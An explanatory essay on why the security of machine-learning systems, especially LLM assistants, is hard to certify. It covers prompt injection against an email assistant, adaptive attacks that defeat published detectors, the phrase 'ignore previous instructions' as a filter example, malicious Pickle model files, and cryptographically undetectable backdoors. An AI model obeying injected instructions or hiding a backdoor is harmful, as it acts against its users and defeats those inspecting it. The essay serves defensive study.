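# Can the security of a machine-learning system be certified? Why detecting known attacks falls short, and what certainty would require

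## What would it mean to certify that a machine-learning system is secure?

Machine-learning security is the branch of computer security that deals with systems whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such systems filter spam, recognise faces and read road signs. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply, also answer questions and carry out tasks. Attackers can make all of these systems misbehave, often without finding a conventional software bug. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces the attacks to the "statistical, data-based nature" of the systems. Certifying such a system means giving evidence that it is secure, which requires first defining what "secure" means and against which attackers.

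### Policy, threat model and certificate

Take an LLM assistant that reads a user's email and can send messages on the user's behalf. The user asks it to summarize the morning's mail or write a reply to a colleague, and it does.

No one can judge whether this assistant is secure without a security policy, which is a statement of what a system must never do or must always do. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider describes a policy as picking out the executions (runs of a program, step by step) that someone has "deemed unacceptable". One of his examples, which is close to the email assistant's case, forbids sending messages after the program has read a file. He draws this rule as a machine with two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" at the first read. The second state has no move for sending, so any run that tries to send after that breaks the policy.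 Two people looking at the same run would agree on whether it broke the rule. Official usage is often looser. The *security policy* entry in NIST's glossary includes "a set of criteria for the provision of security services", and nobody could check a run of a program against that.

Schneider's rule is too strict for the assistant, which could never reply to a message it had read. He notes that, in general, a stronger policy also forbids harmless runs, and in the limit it forbids everything. Most users want something closer to "never pass on what is in my mailbox to someone who should not have it". That is much harder to write down, because it depends on the user's wishes and on runs that never took place. Schneider explains that whether information flowed from one place to another in a given run depends partly on what the output would have been in other possible runs. A workable compromise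 is that the assistant never sends a message the user did not ask for, although what counts as asking is sometimes debatable.

A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), who had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users, describe threat modelling in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* as working out who might want to abuse a system, what those people can do, how they might do it and how large the risk is. For the assistant, the attacker might be a stranger who can send the user unlimited emails and knows which model and defences are in place, but cannot see the assistant's output or alter the model. Each assumption matters, because an assistant that withstands this stranger may fail against someone who supplied part of its training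 data.

A certificate is evidence that a stated property holds under stated assumptions. People use the word for at least three things of very different strength. An engineer might prove that the component of an email assistant that sends mail refuses every address outside the user's contact list. A tester might report, with 95% confidence, that no more than one in a thousand emails of a specified kind causes the assistant to send an unrequested message. Or an auditor might sign a statement that the developer ran a listed set of tests and kept the records. The auditor's statement describes what the developer did, so it can be true even if the assistant leaks mail.

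### How a learned model differs from written code

*Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, an article from the security consultancy NVISO, compares a function that calculates a discount with a request to summarise the notes of an internal meeting. The programmer who writes the function knows that an order of 100 should produce a discount of 10, and a test can check for exactly that number. A correct summary might be three bullet points or two paragraphs, so there is no single output to check against.

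Nobody wrote the rules the model uses to produce its summary, either. Training starts with a network with a very large number of adjustable values, then repeatedly compares its outputs with examples and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error. The result is a function that fits the examples. Those examples are the closest thing the model has to a specification, and they don't specify what should happen on inputs unlike them.

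Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, informally stated the ideal requirement that a model perform its task correctly on all valid inputs and do nothing else. He added that nobody knew how to give this requirement a precise meaning. Even "all valid inputs" is hard to define. One can define the set of all images by a range of pixel values, but that set is far larger than the set of natural images, and part of the reason for using machine learning is to have the computer find the natural ones. Papernot's example is a medical insurer's model that sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, or low risk. The records of a patient who is merely near-sighted belong in none of these categories, but the model will put them in one anyway. The problem is probably worse for the email assistant, since a stranger can put any text into an email.

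One part of the field does have a specification, and it shows what is missing elsewhere. Differential privacy is a requirement on a training procedure *M*. For any two datasets *d* and *d′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*d*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*d′*) ∈ *S*].

In words, changing one person's record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, an increase of about 10.5% when ε = 0.1. The definition assumes nothing about what the attacker knows, so a procedure that meets it also withstands privacy attacks that nobody has invented yet. Papernot wanted a similar framework for security in general, but in 2018 he could offer only a list of questions that anyone building one would have to answer.

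Without a specification, developers test the model on data they held back and report the share of answers it got right. This average predicts performance in use only if the inputs in use resemble the test data. Security needs a statement about the worst case because, as Papernot puts it, adversaries will choose whichever attack benefits them most. Suppose the assistant handles 99.9% of a million test emails correctly. Most users would call it a good assistant, but it mishandled a thousand emails, and an attacker who comes across one of them can send it to every user.

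### Four kinds of attack

Most of the research on attacking models concerns one of the following.

- An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often only slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that vision systems classified as speed limit signs.
- A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. With the email assistant, the attacker would be the user, who might want help with a fraudulent letter.
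- Prompt injection is text from a third party that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. A stranger's email might contain a request to forward a document, which the assistant then carries out as if the user had made it.
- A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker acts before the model goes into use, for instance by adding examples to the training data, and tests that lack the trigger will usually show nothing odd.

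Prompt injection is the main worry for the assistant because an LLM takes in the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text, in which, as NVISO points out, no part has privilege over another. (NIST's terms differ slightly. Vassilev and colleagues call the email case *indirect* prompt injection and count some attacks by users as direct prompt injection.)

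### What a passed test establishes

In 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot's *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* distinguished testing from verification, two ways engineers make systems reliable. Testing means running the system under several conditions and watching for defects. Verification means giving strong reasons to believe that the system will behave properly across a very wide range of conditions, including untried ones. Machine learning had relied almost entirely on testing, and they argued that this is not enough for security because testing gives only a lower bound on the failure rate, while a security guarantee requires an upper bound.

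Let *N* be the number of inputs on which the system breaks its policy. A tester who finds *n* such inputs has shown that *N* is at least *n*. A guarantee would have to show that *N* is at most some number, preferably zero. If every test passes, *n* = 0, and the tester has shown only that *N* is at least zero, which was already known. Goodfellow and Papernot quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who made the same point about ordinary programs: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

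This is a practical problem when there is an attacker, because the attacker can send whatever the tester left out. Goodfellow and Papernot give the example of a model that resists a quick, one-step method of making adversarial examples but may still fail against slower methods that search harder. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure, using attacks from a public contest in which 839 people targeted a simulated email assistant. When the researchers replayed those attacks against a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, 32% succeeded, compared with less than 5% of attacks on earlier benchmarks. The lower figure was accurate for those benchmarks but was a poor guide to what several hundred motivated people could come up with, and there is no reason to think 32% is the maximum either.

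Goodfellow and Papernot qualify this argument. If the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive, statistics can give an upper bound that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed. They observe that bounds from statistical learning theory are often too conservative for engineers to use. More importantly, such bounds normally cover only naturally occurring inputs from the same source as the training data, and an attacker's emails are not a random sample of any data the tester had.

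In 2017, verification methods could prove only that a classifier gives the same answer everywhere within a small neighbourhood of one input. Goodfellow and Papernot raised two objections that faster software would not resolve. First, nobody can list all the inputs that would need such a proof. Second, the neighbourhoods were somewhat arbitrary. They were kept small so that people would agree that everything inside should get the same label, but the full region around the input that should share its label is presumably larger and has a shape that is hard to describe.

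### Making a model repeatable

The lack of a specification stands in the way of certifying an LLM. An LLM can also give two different answers to the same question, but this randomness is a separate problem, and engineers know how to remove it.

Part of the variation is deliberate. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then draws one at random. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero makes the software pick the most probable token every time. Answers still varied at that setting, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, traced the main cause to server load. A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using it, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Because computers round, the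 order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Writing the arithmetic routines to keep the same order for every batch size fixes this. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the fix made the output of the open model Qwen3-8B identical, bit for bit, over 1,000 runs, but reduced throughput by roughly 61.5% in the baseline version. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two popular programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted the approach.

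Suppose the email assistant is fully repeatable. This helps the certifier, because engineers can replay a failure exactly, and one test of an email settles how the assistant handles that email as long as the rest of the mailbox stays the same. But changing a single word creates a new input, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ different hundred-word emails. There is still no rule that sorts the acceptable responses to them from the unacceptable ones. Repeatability also helps the attacker, since an attack that works once will work every time under the same conditions. NVISO likewise concludes that a fixed random seed and zero temperature help with rerunning tests, but that the model can still violate its policy or be manipulated.

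Image classifiers are perhaps the clearest evidence that the difficulty does not depend on randomness. They typically give the same picture the same label every time, yet the whole difficulty Goodfellow and Papernot described arose with classifiers.

### What "certain" could mean

Someone who says that the email assistant is certain to be secure could be making any of three claims.

The strongest claim a certificate could make is that no attack exists. For an assistant that sends messages, this would mean that it never sends one the user did not ask for, no matter what anyone sends it. No number of passed tests can establish this, because a single attack that the tests missed would disprove it. Theorists have also offered proofs that no detector could catch every attack.

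A more modest claim is that no attack exists within a stated bound. The bound might limit the attacker, as in "changing up to five characters of an email never changes what the assistant does", or the harm, as in "whatever the model produces, no message leaves for an address outside the contact list". Mathematical proof is at least conceivable for such a claim, but the bound may not cover what attackers really do. Evtimov and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most relevant attackers of deployed systems cannot make the tiny input changes that the research literature assumes, and don't have to limit themselves to such changes either, so the known defences gave no guarantee against the most likely attacks.

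The remaining claim is statistical. It puts an upper bound on the rate at which attacks succeed, with a stated confidence and under stated conditions, so the policy may still sometimes be broken. Whether a success rate of one in ten thousand is low enough depends on how many attempts an attacker gets and whether those attempts resemble the ones in the test. A patient attacker has considerable control over both.

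Absolute certainty is rare for ordinary software too. Papernot cites the computer scientist Butler Lampson's point that no real-world system is perfectly secure. Burglars can open house locks, and people live with this by weighing the cost of protection against the cost of recovery. Evtimov and colleagues also call perfect security usually impossible, and aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth. They doubt that machine learning is as different from other software as it looks, since security engineers already deal with intermittent bugs and code bases too large for anyone to interpret.

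Ordinary computing gets closest to certainty in cryptography, where the guarantees are bounded. Papernot's example is TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects web connections, whose security in his view benefited from formal analysis and provable guarantees. He argues that much of the progress in cryptography came after cryptographers defined the "security game", meaning exactly what the adversary can do and what counts as winning. For the email assistant, a careful threat model could define what the adversary can do, but what counts as winning is still mostly defined by an English sentence about what the user asked for.

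## Why does a list of known attacks not cover a machine-learning system?

Most antivirus software relies largely on signature detection, which recognises an attack by matching it to a stored pattern from earlier attacks. This method doesn't need a full definition of what an attacker must not achieve. A developer could try to protect the email assistant in the same way, with a filter that rejects messages containing phrases from known prompt injections.

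### How signature detection works

Suppose someone sends a company's staff a malicious program disguised as an invoice, and one of them reports it. A copy reaches an antivirus firm, whose analysts run it on an isolated machine to see what it does. They look for a pattern that distinguishes it, perhaps a sequence of bytes in the part that encrypts the victim's files, and check that ordinary programs don't contain it. The firm sends the pattern to its customers, whose computers block any new file that contains it.

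Adding new attacks to the list takes time. Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning (In) Security*, explain that antivirus firms often give a new sample a generic label and add more specific signatures later. They cite Botacin and colleagues, who followed two collections of malware for 30 days and found that antivirus products took about 19 days to detect most of the threats. The list gives little protection to people whom the malware reaches before then.

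Signature matching is still useful, partly because writing malware takes effort. Attackers reuse code, so many new samples share recognisable parts with old ones, and one pattern can catch files that no analyst has seen. Polymorphic malware changes its own code from copy to copy to avoid a match, but every copy still has to run on the victim's computer and do its damage, which limits how different it can look. Engineers can also often remove the flaw an attack depends on, and then it hardly matters whether the signature catches every variant.

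### Why the cure for database attacks does not carry over

SQL injection is a flaw that engineers know how to remove. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website has a box for looking up a customer by name, and the program pastes the visitor's text into a command that begins "find the customer called". A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name may make the database run it and return the whole customer table.

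A parameterised query protects the shop better than blocking input that resembles known attacks. The program sends the database a command with a marked gap and supplies the visitor's text separately, as the value for the gap. The command's structure is already fixed, so nothing in the text can change it. The database searches for a customer whose name is the entire attack text and finds nobody.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the Centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this remedy has no counterpart for LLMs. In one example, a recruiter's system asks an LLM to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. A developer cannot put the CV in a gap, as the shop did with the customer's name, because the CV, like the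 stranger's email, reaches the model in the same stream of tokens as the request.

According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly. Developers can mark some text as data, or train a model to prioritize instructions over it, but both methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He therefore calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but for LLMs he recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and not using an LLM where the remaining risk is intolerable.

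This argument shows only that current LLMs have no built-in boundary. Training might still make failures very rare, and models have improved a good deal in this respect. But a parameterised query gives a different kind of assurance from a low failure rate, because it holds for every possible input, including attacks nobody has thought of.

### What a pattern would have to match

If developers cannot remove the flaw, the list has to catch every attack that exploits it. Capturing a malicious email, distributing a pattern and comparing new emails with it are no harder than they are for malware. The hard part is finding a pattern that will appear in the next attack but not in harmless email.

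An instruction of ten phrases that can each be worded in three ways has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 forms, before anyone changes the order or the language. Unlike a program, a sentence can still work after every part of it has been reworded. David C warns against blocking "known bad" content such as the phrase "ignore previous instructions", because there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack to avoid the filter.

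A looser pattern would catch more of these variants, but it could also flag harmless mail, such as a security newsletter that quotes phrases on the list. And "please forward the report to the auditors" is an attack if it comes from a stranger but a normal request if it comes from the user's manager, so no pattern in the words can distinguish the two.

### Does a trained detector escape the problem?

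An alternative to listing known attacks is to train a classifier on many examples of attacks and harmless text, so that it learns what attacks have in common. Ceschin and colleagues argue that a machine-learning model is itself just a "weighted signature", and that one can even convert a model into rules for YARA, a standard format for writing malware signatures. Vendors, however, often present such detectors as more flexible than signatures.

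To see what they mean, let *x*ᵢ be 1 if an input has feature *i* and 0 if it does not. A signature that requires three features blocks an input when

*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ = 3.

A simple trained model blocks it when

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ ≥ *t*,

where training sets the weights *w*ᵢ, and the developer picks the threshold *t*. The signature is the special case in which every weight is 1 and *t* = 3. If training produces weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.7, any two of the features are enough, so the model catches variants that the signature would miss. But an attack that relies on some fourth feature adds nothing to the sum and gets through, however harmful it is. An attacker can also shift the balance of features without giving up the attack. Ceschin and colleagues describe malware classifiers that fail when someone pads a malicious file with content copied from harmless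 ones, and compare this to the way polymorphic malware defeats ordinary signatures.

Some vendors claim to detect "zero-day" attacks, meaning attacks that nobody has seen before. A trained model will catch many attacks that are new only in the sense that the sample did not exist yesterday, since many of these are variations on older ones. But if an attack's features are absent from the model, no model will catch it until someone retrains the model.

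Taken literally, the argument applies only to simple models with a fixed list of features. A neural network constructs its own features, and a detector built on a language model may give similar scores to two sentences that have the same meaning but no words in common, which is an advantage over a list of phrases. But the detector is still trained on past attacks, and the attacker still writes the text it classifies.

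*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a way that doesn't depend on the type of model. A detector extracts features φ(*o*) from a retrieved text *o* and bases its decision only on those features. If an attack fails, the attacker can look for another text *o′* that has the same goal but whose features φ(*o′*) the detector accepts. The detector doesn't use the user's task, which would help to distinguish a malicious request to forward a report from a legitimate one.

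Adding newly discovered attacks to the training data can make a model more resistant to other attacks, but it leaves gaps. He and colleagues used a program that generates successful injections to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to resist them. The success rate of fixed attacks absent from the training data fell from 33.3% to 19.6% on average. But for one family of unseen attacks it rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and a fresh automated search for attacks still succeeded in 40.0% of cases, compared with 57.5% before the training. The researchers found that the generated examples clustered around two templates, because the program was rewarded for success and kept repeating what worked, so the examples added less variety than their number suggested.

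Published accuracy figures may also overstate how well trained detectors work, for reasons unrelated to attackers. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten common pitfalls in every one. A typical mistake is to mix old and new samples, so that a detector trains on attacks newer than those it is tested on. Another is to let the detector learn an irrelevant pattern in the data. For example, if most of the attacks come from one region of a network, it may learn to recognise the region. Choosing convenient data also inflates accuracy. Ceschin and colleagues mention a malware classifier that was right about 35% of the time on unfiltered data, and almost 90% after the researchers reduced the number of malware families.

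### Testing with an attacker who adapts

A static evaluation uses attacks written beforehand, without reference to the defence being tested. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows the defence, sees how it responds and revises the attack until it succeeds or the budget runs out. A defence that detects attacks from a known list will look best in a static evaluation, because that evaluation also uses only known attacks.

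*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of the two. It covers 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some add warnings or markers to the prompt, some train the model to resist attacks, and some put a separate detector in front of the model. Two rely on a check that the attacker is assumed not to know about.

The researchers used attacks from four families and picked for each defence the ones they thought most likely to work:

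- gradient methods, which use the model's internal values to calculate which changes to a text would help;
- reinforcement learning, in which an attacking LLM trains on its own successes and failures;
- automated search, in which an LLM proposes variations on the most promising attempts so far;
- human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

All four repeat the same cycle of proposing an attack, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and trying again.

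The attacks achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defences. For the majority of defences, the originally reported rates were near zero. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. Automated search raised it to 96%. For two defences that rely on careful prompt wording, the rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. These figures are the share of attacked tasks for which the search eventually found a working attack, not the share of individual attempts that succeeded.

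Nasr and colleagues tested four trained detectors. The table gives their results on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. The static attack is a fixed template that comes with the benchmark. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed.

| Detector | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median attempts to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
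|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of even the fixed template. PIGuard stopped the template completely and resisted the adaptive search better than the others, but with it the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as before. (The later section on failure rates covers how many false alarms are tolerable when attacks are rare.) Combining several detectors did not solve the problem either. Many of the successful injections did not look like attacks; one that got past Protect AI's detector read like an office notice about record-keeping.

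The results for another model, GPT-5 Mini, show that a static score can be misleading. The fixed template never succeeded against it, even with no defence in place, while the adaptive search succeeded on 75% of tasks. A developer could have put a filter that blocked nothing in front of this model and still accurately reported an attack success rate of zero.

Human attackers did better still. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contest and the automated search covered, while the search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 attempts. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, since hundreds of people could try each scenario and the search ran only once. The best single participant among those who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

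These tests deliberately favoured the attacker. The search received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, which a real attacker may never see, and the researchers did not try to limit the resources the attacks used. They also warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because the benchmarks differed between defences. The tests do show that the original near-zero rates were a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do.

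### What has held up since

He and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with seven of the same defences. With Qwen3-4B as the assistant, the most effective attack on each defence succeeded on average 21.7% of the time when attacks were static and 41.8% when they were adaptive. Adaptive attacks reached 50% against some defences that had low static rates. With a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between static and adaptive attacks was 11.5 percentage points. These results support the earlier finding but probably don't measure the difference cleanly, because the team ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that it had chosen as vulnerable. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another group whose attacks bypassed all eight defences it tested.

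Older attacks are much less effective against the newest models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that static attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. When testers replay injections from a large public contest against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, fewer than 1% succeed. Adaptive attacks also seem to become less effective over time. The only openly available program for generating them that the researchers could reproduce had very little success, even against the previous generation of models.

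The same Google DeepMind researchers then tested whether these models had learned to ignore instructions from third parties or merely to recognise instructions that sound malicious. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants something usually harmless but unrelated to the user's task. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker injects text instructing the assistant to record someone's vital signs. An automated attacker of cooperating AI agents could reliably get models to comply, including models that had looked robust on public benchmarks. Every model's resistance dropped considerably when the researchers used a more capable attacker.

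The result suggests that some of the progress on benchmarks comes from recognising familiar kinds of harm. It doesn't measure how often attackers succeed against the finished product, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini, and a model may well be more likely to do something harmless than something dangerous. They also point out that an attacker could cause harm by combining steps that look innocent individually.

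Two kinds of defence that don't rely on recognising attacks from the text alone have done better. In one, called RETA, He and colleagues train the assistant to check before each action whether it follows from the user's request, which an attacker cannot rewrite. They also reward the program that generates the training attacks for finding new strategies, so that the attacks don't cluster as they had earlier. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates on two models were 2.92% and 3.75%. This is better evidence than a score against a fixed set of attacks, but it comes from the method's own developers, and other defences looked similarly good until outsiders tried to break them.

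The other is a filter in ordinary code that inspects the assistant's output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence set-ups that tried to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Output filtering let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, probably because the defender knows the secret and can program the filter to look for it, without having to anticipate how someone will ask for it. Filtering works less well for a policy such as "send no message that the user did not ask for", where there is no fixed string to look for. A later section covers a related idea, fixed rules on an assistant's actions. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), nobody knew as of June 2026 whether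 such rules would withstand a strong adaptive attacker.

### The case for keeping the list anyway

Defenders of signatures can still argue that most attackers are not determined experts. Many copy an attack from the internet and try it on everyone, and a filter that stops them costs little to run. Nasr and colleagues themselves call detectors a useful but limited component, because detectors are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. David C likewise recommends techniques that make injection harder, but warns buyers about any product that claims to stop it.

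A filter can also force an attacker to make more attempts, and failed attempts are visible. David C suggests logging them, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works and may be detected while doing so. It is less clear how much extra work a filter causes. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of attempts from 13 to 46, which is still trivial for an automated attacker.

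Results from the human contest were mixed. MELON, one of the defences with a secret check, runs the assistant a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same action again. On one challenge, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% for one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If submissions were independent, an attacker would need about 250 attempts on average instead of nine. PromptGuard, which is closer to a signature list, showed no such effect. On its challenge, five of the six models had a higher share of successful submissions with the detector than without it, presumably because of differences in who took part and how hard they tried.

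How much the defender benefits from seeing failed attacks also depends on where the attacker practises. The stranger in the email assistant's threat model could rehearse against a private copy with the same model and defences, then send the user only the email that worked. Anyone can download PromptGuard and Protect AI's detector, so an attacker can rehearse against them without leaving a trace in the defender's logs.

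The downside of a filter depends mostly on how much it disrupts legitimate work. A phrase list that almost never blocks a real email is probably worth having, even if it catches only copied attacks. With PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed about half of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise complete, and few users would accept that loss to make an attacker try a few dozen more times.

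## Can a scanner find tampering inside a model?

A filter on incoming email does not protect against an attacker who has already tampered with the model. The developer of an email assistant often starts with a model that someone else trained, perhaps from Hugging Face, a site that hosts millions of them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a language model consists of weights, the large tables of numbers produced by training, and code that turns those numbers into answers. An attacker can tamper with either, so "scanning a model" can mean looking for malicious code in its files or for a backdoor in its weights. Malicious code is an ordinary software problem, and developers can avoid its main form. Backdoors are much harder to rule out, and for some kinds of model, inspection provably cannot do so.

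### Malicious code in the file

Many model files use Pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A Pickle file contains instructions that an interpreter follows to rebuild the saved object. These instructions can fetch a function by name and call it. Ordinary models use such calls to reassemble their parts, but an attacker can name a function that runs commands on the computer as soon as someone loads the model.

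*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found Pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories that appeared on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM published some of these files, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

A scanner reads the file's instructions without running them and checks which functions they would fetch. ModelScan compares the function names with a list of dangerous functions, Fickling with a list of permitted ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, with both. This is signature detection again, and it has the same trouble with context. The Python function getattr, which looks up part of an object by name, appears in attacks but also in a popular family of image-recognition models. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the files in the survey "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing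 malicious.

They then tested the three scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The last two columns count only the files each scanner could scan.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files passed as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

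The last column understates how many malicious files the older scanners missed. ModelScan passed seven as safe. Since that was 8.4% of those it scanned, it must have scanned 83 of the 92, so 16 went unflagged, including the nine it didn't scan. PickleScan's zero leaves out at least seven malicious files whose packaging kept it from finding the instructions. Ordinary machine-learning software would have found and run those instructions, and a user who assumed that a file with no result was safe would have opened all seven files.

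How much a scanner misses also depends on which attacks it faces. According to *ShadowPickle* (2026), scanners detected about 95% of attacks in an older collection but only 50% to 58% in a newer one.

DITTO does better because it traces what the file would do with each suspicious function, then asks an LLM whether that looks like normal loading. Its results depend on which LLM it uses. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it missed none of the 92 malicious files, but with the small model GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24. Qin and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could mislead the LLM by putting text in the file, a form of prompt injection, and they have run only preliminary tests of this.

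Developers can avoid the risk of malicious code in Pickle files by refusing to load them. Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF hold only data in a fixed layout, with no instruction for calling a function, so loading a file doesn't run an attacker's code unless the program that reads it has a bug. Like the parameterised query, these formats protect against attacks nobody has thought of yet. Some loaders try to make Pickle safe by allowing only approved functions, but one of these, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation.

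A safe file format such as Safetensors doesn't protect against separate scripts that come with a model. It also doesn't change what the model's weights do, so a backdoored model converted to Safetensors still has its backdoor.

### A backdoor that no efficient inspector can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on applications it held back. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The company could sell these alterations to applicants.

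In the formal version, the planter has two programs. One trains a model *h̃* and produces a key. The other takes any input *x* and the key, and returns a nearby input *x′* for which the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient inspector *A* can tell *h̃* from a model *h* that honest training would have produced:

|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1]| ≤ negl(*n*).

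Here *A* outputs 1 to accept a model, and *n* is a security parameter, roughly the size of the problem an inspector would have to solve. "Efficient" means the inspector's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, and negl(*n*) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in *n*. The result has two versions, which differ in what the inspector can see.

If the inspector can only send the model queries, a planter can hide a backdoor in any classifier by using digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The planter builds a signature check into the model, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's answer. Otherwise the model behaves exactly as before. To find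 even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, the inspector would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

An inspector who can read this model may notice the signature check, since Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide it. (Even then, the inspector could not find an input that sets it off.) For a backdoor that remains hidden from a reader, they have a proof for a much narrower class of models, networks with a single hidden layer of random features. The main example computes

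*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)) ),

where ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The algorithm draws the numbers *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random and leaves them alone, so training sets only the weights *w*ᵢ. The planter runs this algorithm faithfully on the client's own data and cheats only in the random draw. The rigged draw makes every cosine change sign when someone adds the secret key to the input. The sum then changes sign too, and so does the answer.

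Even an inspector who sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors to tell rigged numbers from genuine ones. That problem is at least as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers rely on the same difficulty for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A similar backdoor works in single-layer networks that use another common building block, the ReLU, assuming that a different problem, sparse PCA, is hard. Anyone who sees an input before and after it is altered can find the key to this kind of backdoor by subtracting one from the other, a weakness the signature version lacks.

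If an efficient inspector never certifies a backdoored model of this kind, it will almost never certify an honest one either, because the inequality allows the two probabilities of certification to differ only negligibly. The same holds for a certificate of robustness. An honest model might have no adversarial examples while its backdoored counterpart has one next to every input, and no efficient inspection could tell them apart.

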